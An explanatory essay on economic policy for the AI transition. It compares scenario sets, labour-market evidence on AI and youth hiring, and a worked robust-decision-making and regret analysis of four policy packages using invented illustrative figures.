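# Designing AI transition policy that works whether AI progress is fast or slow

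## Why the speed of AI progress matters for economic policy

AI transition policy covers the measures that governments use, or could use, to help people through the changes that artificial intelligence (AI) brings to work and income. Some, such as unemployment insurance and job training, are old, while others, such as a regular cash payment to every adult, exist mostly as proposals. Nearly all suit one pace of change better than another. A two-year retraining course makes sense for workers whose occupation is shrinking over fifteen years, but it is close to useless if the jobs it prepares them for disappear before they finish.

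Nobody knows how fast AI will progress, and the plausible range is very wide. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years from 2026 to 2030 under several assumptions. It is a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic. In the scenario with modest change, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the scenario with extreme change, nearly one in five workers in cognitive jobs is unemployed by 2030, and workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent.

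### Three different speeds

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from today's abilities to being able to do most economically valuable work. It is easy to confuse this change in what the technology can do with adoption by businesses or changes in the labour market, which happen at their own speeds.

Growth in AI ability is usually measured by the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The agent's time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The time horizon of the best models rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, according to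 *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a planning document from the British government's Government Office for Science (GO-Science). That is one doubling roughly every three months. A model with a 12-hour time horizon still fails about half the tasks of that length, and GO-Science warns that the measure does not capture messier kinds of cognitive work, so the model cannot necessarily stand in for an employee for 12 hours.

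The adoption of AI by firms and public bodies can lag far behind what the technology can do. A company that buys a capable system still has to connect it to its records, check its output, settle who is liable for mistakes and change who does what. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) gives the example of self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to become reliable because developers had to deal with one unusual situation after another.

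In the labour market, heavy use of AI does not necessarily cause much displacement, meaning the loss of jobs, or of demand for a kind of work, because AI does the work instead. A firm whose accountants start working twice as fast can dismiss half of them, take on twice as many clients, or stop hiring graduates, and each choice would affect the unemployment figures differently. At a 2026 conference of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, said that unemployment was rising much more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI than for everyone else, according to SIEPR. This was around the time AI time horizons reached 12 hours.

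In GO-Science's first set of AI scenarios, from 2023, job losses were a sub-heading of adoption. After comments from reviewers, GO-Science separated the two to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how AI affects their jobs.

Much of the public debate over AI and jobs is about which of these speeds will hold back the others. Tawil sorts the main voices into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labour within roughly a decade. The "patient" expect the same technology to take several decades, because its abilities will hit limits and firms will be slow to reorganise, so they disagree with the alarmed about capability and adoption. The "excited" can accept that both will advance quickly and still expect more jobs eventually, since they think cheaper production will create new demand for human work.

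### A temporary shock or a lasting scarcity of jobs

The kind of help people need depends on whether new jobs replace the ones lost. In a temporary shock, joblessness rises and then fades as workers move to other jobs, whereas lasting job scarcity is a persistent fall in demand for human labour across the economy.

In a temporary shock, displaced workers can find other jobs but need support until they do. A dismissed bookkeeper needs rent money for some months, information about who is hiring, and perhaps a training course. Unemployment insurance and job search help meet those needs well. If jobs stay scarce, the same support no longer works. Time-limited benefits run out while the bookkeeper is still looking, and training helps one applicant get hired ahead of another without adding vacancies. People then need replacement income that does not depend on finding a job or stop on a set date.

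The opposite mistake is expensive too. If a government brings in a permanent payment to everybody for a slump that would have passed in two years, it uses up money that could have gone to the people who lost their jobs. Anthropic has tried to avoid this by tying the type of help to how high unemployment rises. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, a newsletter from a non-profit that works on the economics of AI, summarises the company's proposal: wage insurance (a top-up for people whose new job pays less than the old one) and investment accounts now, larger unemployment insurance if joblessness reaches recession levels, and payments similar to a basic income only if it exceeds anything on record. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) similarly proposes different policies for each phase, with the effects of AI arriving in waves.

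Both schemes need somebody to recognise whether the country faces a temporary shock or a lasting scarcity, and in the first months the two look alike because people lose their jobs and claim benefits in both. Some outcomes also fit neither category. In one of the British futures, displaced office workers eventually find jobs in care, hospitality and construction at much lower wages. An economist who looked only at the unemployment rate would call that a temporary shock, but the workers would probably disagree.

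### Three groups of measures

Labour measures help people keep or find work. The main example is unemployment insurance. Employers, and in some countries workers, pay into it, and people who lose a job through no fault of their own receive part of their old wage for a limited time, normally only if they look for a new job.

Income measures give people money whether or not they have a job or want one. The simplest version is a monthly payment to every adult. Public infrastructure here means the systems a state uses to reach people, such as a payment system that can send money to every household within days.

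Governments usually discuss benefits and the systems that administer them in separate ministries, but a cash payment can't arrive faster than the delivery system allows, and unemployment insurance depends on the office that handles the claims. There is therefore a case for treating them as one policy portfolio, a set of measures that a government chooses for how they perform together across several possible futures.

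### The futures that governments plan against

Because forecasts disagree so much, governments and institutes have turned to scenarios, which are detailed descriptions of possible futures rather than predictions. Three sets now come up often. GO-Science published five scenarios in June 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper from February, describes four. *Steering AI's Economic Impacts, Before They Arrive*, which the non-profit Partnership on AI prepared for a July 2026 workshop with the Windfall Trust, describes two. The numbers in the GO-Science rows are scores from 1 to 5.

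| Source | Future | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens to jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science | Slow Burn | 1: many digital tasks, weak on open-ended ones | 1: losses mostly in junior posts |
| | Open Frontier | 1: as in Slow Burn | 3: significant layoffs in exposed sectors; most find new work, often at lower pay |
| | Augmented Growth | 3: most tasks of a remote worker | 2: stable unemployment, many new roles |
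| | Transformation Economy | 3: as in Augmented Growth | 4: unemployment at recession levels |
| | Take-Off | 5: better than experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 5: unemployment above recession levels |
| Hobbs and colleagues | Progress Stalls | Roughly the abilities of 2025 | No assumption |
| | Progress Slows | Well-defined tasks of hours or days | No assumption |
| | Progress Continues | Many professional digital tasks of about a month | No assumption |
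| | Progress Accelerates | Human level or above at most or all cognitive tasks | No assumption |
| Partnership on AI | Slow | Still improving, at a falling rate | Too few hours, unstable earnings, little open unemployment |
| | Fast | Improving faster than now, robots included | Jobs disappear faster than new ones appear |

The British set of scenarios is the most useful of the three for economic policy because it scores capability, adoption and displacement separately. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and most firms use AI to produce more. In Transformation Economy, an AI system costs far less than an employee, most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of displaced workers find new work. Adoption is only one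 point higher in Transformation Economy, at 5 against 4, so most of the difference comes from how firms use AI. In Open Frontier, AI is much weaker than in Augmented Growth but displaces more workers, partly because cheap models that anyone can download and adapt let firms automate at little cost. A finance ministry that tracked only the progress of AI models would therefore rank these scenarios incorrectly by displacement.

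The scenarios also differ in how easily a government could pay for help. In Transformation Economy, most profits go abroad, lost wages reduce spending, and wage tax revenue falls while welfare costs rise. In Take-Off, the economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, but joblessness is similar to that in Transformation Economy or worse, and the gains go mostly to people who own assets. There is more money to tax in Take-Off, but a tax system that relies on wages would miss much of it.

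GO-Science gave its scenarios no probabilities and left out any response by the British government, so that departments can test their own policies against each one. It acknowledges that the scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely adopted, which is somewhat doubtful. It mentions only in its limitations that firms might be slow to use powerful AI because of law, cost or habit.

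Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for AI capability and make no assumptions about jobs. They base the scenarios partly on the time horizon, the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In Progress Continues, the horizon keeps doubling about every seven months, as it has in recent years, and reaches 24 days by mid-2030. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30 percent longer, and the horizon reaches 2 days. In Progress Accelerates, each doubling comes 10 percent faster than the last, and the horizon passes a month. In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once more, to 4 hours, and then plateaus. They compare that plateau to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at around 500 knots.

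The evidence in Hobbs and colleagues' paper stops in October 2025, and their slowest scenario now looks too low. Models reached 12 hours in February 2026, already three times the figure for 2030 under Progress Stalls, so if AI does plateau, it will be at a higher level than that scenario assumes. The doubling time between 2024 and 2026 was three months, much shorter than the seven months behind Progress Continues, so a planner who treats that scenario as the middle case may be underestimating the pace of progress. The experts whom Hobbs and colleagues consulted expected, with low confidence, something between Progress Slows and Progress Continues, and none of them would rule out a wide range of outcomes on either side.

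The Slow and Fast futures draw in part on the OECD paper and add the jobs it leaves out. Partnership on AI explains well why the Slow future has its own problems. More people work on short contracts or for fewer hours than they want, and their income swings from month to month, but the headline unemployment rate stays low, so nothing prompts politicians to act. Aid triggered by a jump in unemployment would not reach these people. The Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes one of its earlier exercises, which had the same pattern in a richer economy. Participants imagined a 2030 in which economic growth had nearly doubled while underemployment had risen from 8 to 14 percent. In the Fast future, job losses and the concentration of wealth arrive well before tax and welfare systems, which were built for gradual change, can adjust.

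Using only two scenarios, Slow and Fast, keeps a workshop manageable, but it assumes that stronger AI always brings worse disruption. That leaves out scenarios like Open Frontier, where modest AI puts many people out of work, and Augmented Growth, where strong AI displaces few. A policy package that works in both Slow and Fast has not yet been tested against those cases.

### Choosing before the speed is known

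Governments cannot simply wait to see how fast AI progresses, because policy measures take time to work. The lead time between deciding on a measure and its first effect on people can be weeks if an existing programme only needs more money, or years if there is no programme yet. *The Future of Work*, by the AI policy non-profit Fathom, argues for acting now because the plausible futures call for very different responses and the institutions for any of them take years to build.

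One way out is to look for measures that are worth having in every future, but advice that suits every future can become very general. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* lists such "no-regret" strategies for businesses, and the first is "Start small, build fast, scale what works". That is probably good advice in any future, but it is too general to settle a budget. Others have tried to be more specific. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), an essay by two economists at Google DeepMind on preparing for AI with general human-level abilities, assessed eleven policies, partly on how well each would last across different scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) gathered the lessons of 26 policy games at the American research institute RAND, in which players had to cope with severe economic disruption from AI.

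The conflict returns when governments choose specific measures, though. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that participants at the July workshop who were thinking about countries outside the United States tended to see training as an answer to the Slow future and social protection as an answer to the Fast one. Many participants doubted that anything they had discussed was big enough for Fast. A government that prepares only for gradual change may have nothing ready if jobs disappear quickly, but one that builds at full scale for the fast case may spend heavily on a problem that never comes. What should a government do now, if the measure that fits one speed fails at another and some preparations for fast change have to start before anyone can tell that the change is fast?

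## How the pace of change turns into job loss

AI progress can lead to job loss in three steps. AI becomes more capable, firms adopt it, and managers dismiss workers or leave vacancies unfilled. Each step moves at its own speed. A delay at any step can spread the job losses from a sudden technical advance over many years, but it can also hold them back until many happen at once.

### From what AI can do to how many workers firms need

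METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of work. It tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Workers with experience of each task scored the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models reached that standard on about 60 percent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was above 70 percent.

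Mertens and colleagues found that AI's chance of success was less than 7 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long, whereas in METR's tests success drops steeply as tasks get longer. When the drop is steep, each improvement in the models takes AI from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, which Mertens and colleagues compare to a crashing wave. Their own results look more like a rising tide, with AI getting somewhat better at almost everything each year. That gives workers more warning but fewer safe jobs to move to, because AI will be improving at other desk jobs too.

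If the trend continues, models will succeed on 88 to 97 percent of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat that as an upper bound, since growth in computing power may slow down, but the latest evidence makes that bound less certain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic* (November 2026) uses the company's internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Earlier that year, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) named AI speeding up AI research as one way progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030.

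The next step, adoption, is slower. Mertens and colleagues put all the information the models needed in the prompt, but a real firm would first have to find it. They also warn that the cost of adopting AI could hold back small firms in particular. In France, 67 percent of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of 2026, according to a Banque de France survey by Genre and Parpais (2026), but only 31 percent of those firms had seen productivity gains. The most common obstacle to using it more was a lack of use cases, which 38 percent of firms named. Cheaper models, competitors who have already cut their costs, and AI agents that can work with a firm's existing software would all speed up adoption.

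Reliability may matter more than any of these. If a model gets 70 percent of its answers right and nobody knows which ones, a person still has to check them all, and the firm saves little. At 97 percent, the firm might check only a sample. So a steady rise in ability could lead to a sudden fall in a business's need for staff once the error rate drops below what that business can tolerate.

Whether firms then need fewer workers depends on how much more their customers buy. Researchers cannot yet tell whether this extra demand outweighs the work that AI takes over, because firms' adoption is still modest and the period studied is short (DG Trésor, the economics directorate of the French finance ministry, *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, 2026).

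### An occupation of a million people

Suppose AI reduces the need for workers in some occupation. An invented example shows why the speed matters. The occupation has 1,000,000 workers, and 4 percent leave each year to retire or do something else. While demand is stable, employers hire 40,000 people a year to replace them.

| | Demand falls 3% a year | Demand falls 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that disappear in year one | 30,000 | 150,000 |
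| Workers who leave by themselves in year one | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| New hires in year one | 10,000 | 0 |
| Layoffs in year one | 0 | 110,000 |
| Layoffs in year two | 0 | 93,500 |
| Laid-off workers still waiting for retraining after two years, with 30,000 places a year | 0 | 143,500 |

In the slow case, nobody has to lose a job, because employers cut positions by replacing only a quarter of the people who leave. The whole loss falls on the 30,000 newcomers who would otherwise have found work there each year. They are hard to help through unemployment insurance because many have never had a job.

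In the fast case, demand for workers falls 15 percent a year and 4 percent of workers leave anyway, so employers lay off 11 percent of the workforce each year. That is 110,000 people in the first year and 93,500 in the second, when the workforce has shrunk to 850,000. In the slow case, demand falls a fifth as fast and there are no layoffs, because ordinary departures can absorb a decline of up to 4 percent a year.

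The retraining programme takes 30,000 people a year, which would be more than enough in the slow case. In the fast case, 80,000 people are waiting after one year and 143,500 after two. If demand kept falling at the same rate, the queue would grow for eight years and reach about 294,000, more than the number still working in the occupation. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because many people would find other work without a course. But they also depend on retraining working, and such programmes have a mixed record.

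The 4 percent departure rate is likely to vary. Retirements can absorb more of a decline in occupations with many older workers than in occupations with mostly younger workers, such as software development. People also leave their jobs less often when other jobs are scarce. If only 2 percent left each year, the slow case would produce 10,000 layoffs a year, even if the technology progressed at the same pace.

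### What the job figures show so far

The best-known American evidence looks like the slow case. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of the exposed young workers is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed groups, up from 15 percent a year earlier.

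Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. The gap among young workers comes from employers hiring fewer of them. Young workers in exposed occupations lost or left their jobs less often after 2022, and the decline was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations.

It is less clear that AI is the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment growth for the youngest group was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to 9 points. Also accounting for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt recent graduates, or AI may have hurt graduates in particular, because language models are best at the kind of knowledge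 that people learn from textbooks. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) accept that young workers in these fields are struggling, but they consider the AI explanation flawed. Two findings count against their view. The gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mostly use AI as an assistant, employment is flat or growing. AI probably explains part of the 19 percent, but nobody has shown how much.

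French data show a similar pattern. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28.3 percent since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap narrows with age. The figures come from a study of more than 1,500 occupations by the Banque de France and the business school HEC. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the bank by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, adds that fewer permanent contracts are ending as well, and that total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

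In Canada, youth hiring fell more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in the jobs most open to replacement by it, the opposite of the American and French results. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased separations. In jobs with little exposure to AI, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell by about a sixth, from 4 percent in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3 percent in the six months before August 2026. In the jobs most open to replacement, it fell by about a sixteenth, from 3.2 to 3 percent. CSLS (2026), a Canadian research centre on living standards, attributes more than 89 percent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring.

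Canada's experience shows that falling youth hiring is a poor indicator of AI's effect on jobs. Young people are the ones looking for first jobs, so any slowdown hits them first, and Canada has also had American tariffs and large swings in immigration. The two national results do not necessarily conflict, because a household survey of everyone from 15 to 29 could miss a problem concentrated among 22- to 25-year-olds in certain occupations, which payroll records can pick up. Institut du Québec (2026) reports that young information technology workers in Quebec have lost jobs since ChatGPT's release, but says it cannot establish AI as the cause.

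### When firms blame AI

Employers' explanations do not settle whether AI caused a layoff. The first waves of layoffs that firms attributed to AI came mainly in finance and information technology, the industries most exposed to it, according to DG Trésor, but AI is sometimes a pretext. A company may blame AI because that sounds modern, rather than admit that it hired too many people and look badly run.

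Programming is the obvious place to look for AI's effect on hiring. The Canadian hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding fell from 2.5 percent in 2022 to 1.9 percent in 2026. But it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, and Tahsin Mehdi, one of the economists behind the Statistics Canada study, told the Canadian Press that firms may simply have hired too many people during the pandemic. AI and earlier overhiring could both be reducing hiring at the same company.

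Dismissed workers need the same help at first, whether their firm overhired or is automating. But a firm that overhired stops cutting jobs once it is back to a normal size, while one that is automating may keep cutting for years. Layoff announcements can also understate the effect of AI, because a company that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce. So far, most of the adjustment seems to happen this way.

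This may change as the technology matures. One speaker at a hearing in the French Assemblée nationale said that firms naturally begin by limiting their hiring while a technology is immature, and that a second phase follows if AI agents work as promised. French firms in the Banque de France survey expect a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, according to Genre and Parpais.

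### How a recession could bring the losses together

Firms do not always cut staff as soon as they can, because reorganising is disruptive and dismissals are expensive and damage goodwill. A company with growing sales may prefer to keep its existing arrangements, but a recession removes these reasons to wait.

This happened with earlier forms of automation. Routine occupations in the United States, such as clerical and factory work, have made up a shrinking share of employment since the 1980s. Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that almost all of this loss occurred during recessions and that the jobs did not return in the recoveries, although the decline looks gradual over several decades. Hershbein and Kahn (2018), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, found that employers in the American cities hit hardest by the 2007–2009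 recession raised the skill requirements in their job advertisements more than employers elsewhere, and invested more in equipment.

The same can happen in the occupation of a million people. Suppose AI reduces the need for workers by 3 percent a year, as in the slow case, but for four years firms lay off no one and replace everyone who leaves. In the fifth year a recession comes and they cut their staff to the number they need, about 859,000, eliminating about 141,000 jobs in a single year. If 40,000 people leave on their own, employers lay off 101,000, or 121,000 if only 20,000 leave because other jobs are scarce. That is as bad as the first year of the fast case, even though the technology need not have caused any layoffs. Any jobs lost because the recession reduced sales would be additional.

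Nobody knows how many such postponed cuts exist today. More French firms use AI than have gained from it, which suggests that many have the tools but have not yet reorganised around them. That would leave room for a catch-up. But some of these firms may find that the tools do not save much work, and firms short of cash may put off new projects.

AI could also cause the recession. In the United States, its first effect on demand has been faster business investment in digital assets, according to *Avec l’essor de l’intelligence artificielle générative, l’investissement numérique tire davantage la croissance* (2026), from the French statistics office Insee. If that investment fell sharply, the economy would weaken when firms already had AI systems they could use in place of workers. This would look like an ordinary downturn at first, so a government could easily plan for the return of jobs that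 had been permanently lost.

### Whether wages rise or collapse

Over a longer period, the effect on jobs depends on how much work remains that only people can do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform every task humans can. The model divides work into small tasks of different complexity. As computing improves, machines take over increasingly complex tasks, and people do the rest.

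Two forces then act on wages. Automation pushes workers into a shrinking set of tasks, which lowers pay. Investment in machines raises total output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable because the tasks complement each other. In the model, while machines are plentiful and the number of workers stays the same, wages rise if output grows faster than the human share of tasks shrinks. For example, if people do half of all tasks and output is 100, the product of the two is 50. If automation cuts their share to 30 percent while output doubles, the product is 60 and wages have risen. If their share later falls to 10 percent while output reaches 300, the product is 30 and wages are lower than at the start.

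Whether wages keep rising or collapse depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. If there is no limit, and enough of the work is very complex, machines never learn to do all of it and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it, and a worker can then earn no more than it costs a machine to do the same job. Wages can fall before that point if automation outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh compare a business-as-usual scenario with two others, in which AGI arrives in 20 years and in 5. The sooner it arrives, the less capital an economy can build up before machines can do every task.

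A finance minister could take good wage growth as proof that workers are adapting well, but in this model a collapse in wages might follow within a few years. The model also assumes that everyone who wants a job gets one at the going wage. Real employers rarely cut pay, so some of the model's fall in wages would probably be unemployment in practice. Consistent with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues have found so far that the adjustment among young American workers has shown up in the number of jobs rather than in base pay.

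### What forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger et al., 2026) surveyed five groups about the future of the US economy: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records, and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but only a small decline in the share of adults who work or look for work.

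They also asked people to suppose that progress is rapid and that AI surpasses humans at many mental and physical tasks. In that case, the experts expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 percent to about 55 percent by 2050, with AI causing roughly half of the drop. That is far milder than the extreme scenario for 2030 from Korinek, Jones and colleagues. If the drop were spread evenly over 24 years, it would resemble the slow case in the occupation example. But nothing in the forecast implies an even spread, and most of the drop could come during a few recessions.

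The experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain even if a government waited for better measurements of AI's abilities.

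## Testing a set of policies against many possible futures

Governments have no agreed forecast of AI's economic effects to plan around. Published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). By 2035, the lowest and highest estimates differ by nearly a quadrillion dollars.

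Policy analysts usually start with a best estimate of the future and recommend the option that does best if that estimate is right. This works well when people trust the estimate. When they do not, according to *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013), it leads to gridlock, where people argue over the forecast instead of the policy, or to overconfidence, where they choose a policy that fails if the forecast is wrong.

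Tawil argues that there is a case for starting to act on AI and jobs before knowing whether the alarmed, the patient or the excited are right. That is probably true of some measures, but a large permanent payment to every adult looks much more sensible to the alarmed than to the patient. Analysts can check each measure using robust decision making, a method from the research institute RAND. They start with a policy rather than a forecast, use a computer model to test it in hundreds or thousands of futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails.

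### How robust decision making works

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) sets out a method for making decisions under deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the main forces interact, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value those outcomes. Economic policy for AI has all three problems. Economists disagree about whether cheaper production will create enough new jobs, and nobody has reliable odds for the different speeds of progress. People would also disagree about whether a rich country where most adults live on public payments had done well.

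No policy is likely to be best in all of these futures, so analysts look for a robust one, which does reasonably well compared with the alternatives in a wide range of futures and by the standards of people with different values. Lempert, Popper and Bankes tried this on sustainable development in the twenty-first century and found that no fixed strategy was robust. Robust strategies are often adaptive, meaning they change as new information arrives.

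The first step is to frame the decision. Officials, experts and the people a policy would affect list the possible policies, such as longer unemployment benefits, and the uncertainties they cannot control, such as how quickly firms adopt AI. They also agree on how to measure success. For AI and jobs, the measures might be the number of households that lose more than a fifth of their income and the cost to the budget. Analysts then need a model that calculates how well each policy does on those measures under each set of assumptions.

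Several models of AI and the economy could help test policies against different possible futures. *GATE* (2025) describes one that users can run in an online sandbox, changing its parameters and adding policy interventions. Anthropic has released an interactive tool that lets users test their own assumptions about how productive or disruptive AI will be, according to Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026).

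The structure of a model can matter as much as the numbers that go into it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares several ways AI could enter the economy. If AI remains a tool, inequality rises at first and then falls back towards its old level. If production no longer needs human thinking, growth probably accelerates and inequality necessarily rises. An analyst who modeled only the first case could change the parameters thousands of times without seeing a lasting rise in inequality. This is a good reason to work with several models at once, as *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) recommends.

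In the second step, the analysts test each policy in many possible futures. One run might combine longer unemployment benefits with a future in which AI's time horizon doubles every three months, half of all firms reorganise around AI within four years, and most displaced workers find new jobs within a year. The next run changes one or more of those assumptions. Testing four policies in a thousand futures takes 4,000 runs.

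RAND did this for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, as Lempert and colleagues describe in their 2013 summary. In 2005, the agency planned to increase groundwater use by 75 percent and recycled water use by 600 percent, without considering climate change. RAND ran the plan through 200 futures that differed in climate, the cost of imported water, the use of water-saving technology, and how well the agency carried out its plan. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including shortages, was at least 20 percent above the best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

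The third step is to find out what the failures have in common. RAND looked at six uncertain factors and found that the plan became too expensive only when three conditions occurred together: at least 10 percent less rain and snow, at least 3 percent less water seeping into the aquifers, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water. If only one or two of these happened, the plan would do reasonably well.

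The same kind of search works on the invented occupation of a million people, where a retraining programme has 30,000 places a year. The programme can keep up if the yearly fall in demand for workers is no more than 3 percentage points above the share who leave on their own. If 4 percent leave each year, it can handle a 7 percent fall in demand, but if only 2 percent leave, it falls behind when demand falls by more than 5 percent. It also falls behind if a recession causes several years of postponed cuts to happen at once. These failures all involve many layoffs in the same year.

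The fourth step is to revise the policy, test it again and weigh the trade-offs. RAND tried a version of the water plan that kept the same early actions but had the agency check every five years whether demand was outgrowing supply, and act if the gap passed a set size. This reduced failures from about 120 to about 30. Adopting every near-term improvement on the agency's list would have removed almost all of them, but would have been the hardest option to carry out. The agency chose the flexible plan with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which left 25 failures.

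Most of the improvement came from checking and responding, which required no extra construction at the start. AI policy may not be able to gain as much with so little upfront work. A water shortage builds up over years, so checking every five years can be enough, but AI's abilities can change greatly in a fraction of that time.

### Regret and three ways to choose

Robust decision making shows where each policy fails, but somebody still has to choose between policies that fail in different places. Suppose a government has four packages and considers three speeds of change:

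- **Current programmes** leaves unemployment insurance and training as they are.
- **Large basic income now** starts a substantial payment to every adult straight away.
- **Job-loss insurance only** gives better benefits to people who lose their jobs and nothing to anyone else.
- **Prepared capacity with triggered expansion** sets up the laws and payment systems in advance, keeps spending low, and enlarges the help when an indicator such as unemployment crosses a set value.

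The numbers below are invented. Each is a loss that combines wasted public money with hardship the package fails to prevent, so lower is better.

| Package | Slow change | Medium change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current programmes | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| Large basic income now | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Job-loss insurance only | 5 | 10 | 120 |
| Prepared capacity with triggered expansion | 10 | 15 | 50 |

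Regret is how much worse a package turns out than the best package would have been in the same future. If L(p, f) is the loss from package p in future f, the regret is

$$R(p,f) = L(p,f) - \min_{q} L(q,f)$$

where the last term is the smallest loss that any available package q achieves in that future. The smallest losses here are 0 for slow change, 10 for medium change and 20 for fast change. Subtracting them from each column gives the regrets.

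| Package | Slow change | Medium change | Fast change | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current programmes | 0 | 30 | 180 | 180 |
| Large basic income now | 80 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| Job-loss insurance only | 5 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Prepared capacity with triggered expansion | 10 | 5 | 30 | 30 |

One way to choose is to take the package with the smallest worst regret. That is prepared capacity, at 30, although it isn't the best package in any column. Current programmes are best if change is slow, insurance if it is medium, and the basic income if it is fast, but each can do badly in another future. Regret also leaves out harm that no package on the list could have prevented. Prepared capacity loses 50 points in the fast future, but the best package loses 20 there too, so the regret is 30.

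Another way is to set a minimum standard and choose the package that meets it in the most futures. If the government can accept any loss up to 60, prepared capacity passes in all three futures and each of the other packages fails in one. The result depends on the standard, though. With a limit of 80, the basic income also passes in all three. With a limit of 40, all four packages pass in two futures out of three, so they tie, even though the failure is a loss of 50 for prepared capacity and 200 for current programmes.

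The traditional method is to choose by expected value. The government gives each future a probability, multiplies each package's loss in that future by the probability, and adds up the results. If the futures are equally likely, the expected loss is 80 for current programmes, about 47 for the basic income, 45 for insurance and 25 for prepared capacity. Averaging regrets instead of losses would produce the same ranking, because calculating regret subtracts the same amount from every package's loss in a given future.

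### How much the answer depends on the inputs

All three rules can favour prepared capacity here, but I could have chosen numbers that favoured another package, and so could a ministry that preferred one. The loss of 50 from prepared capacity when change is fast is the first figure to check, because it assumes that the expansion works, and triggers can fail. If that loss rose above 100, the worst regret would rise above 80, and the basic income would be the better choice under the regret rule.

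The choice of futures matters just as much. If the government left out fast change because it seemed far-fetched, the worst regret would be 5 for insurance and 10 for prepared capacity, so the government would choose insurance. Lempert, Popper and Bankes try to reduce this problem by using hundreds to millions of scenarios, so that at least one resembles what happens. But even a large set can leave out the important future if every scenario comes from a model in which, for example, displaced workers always find new jobs within a few years.

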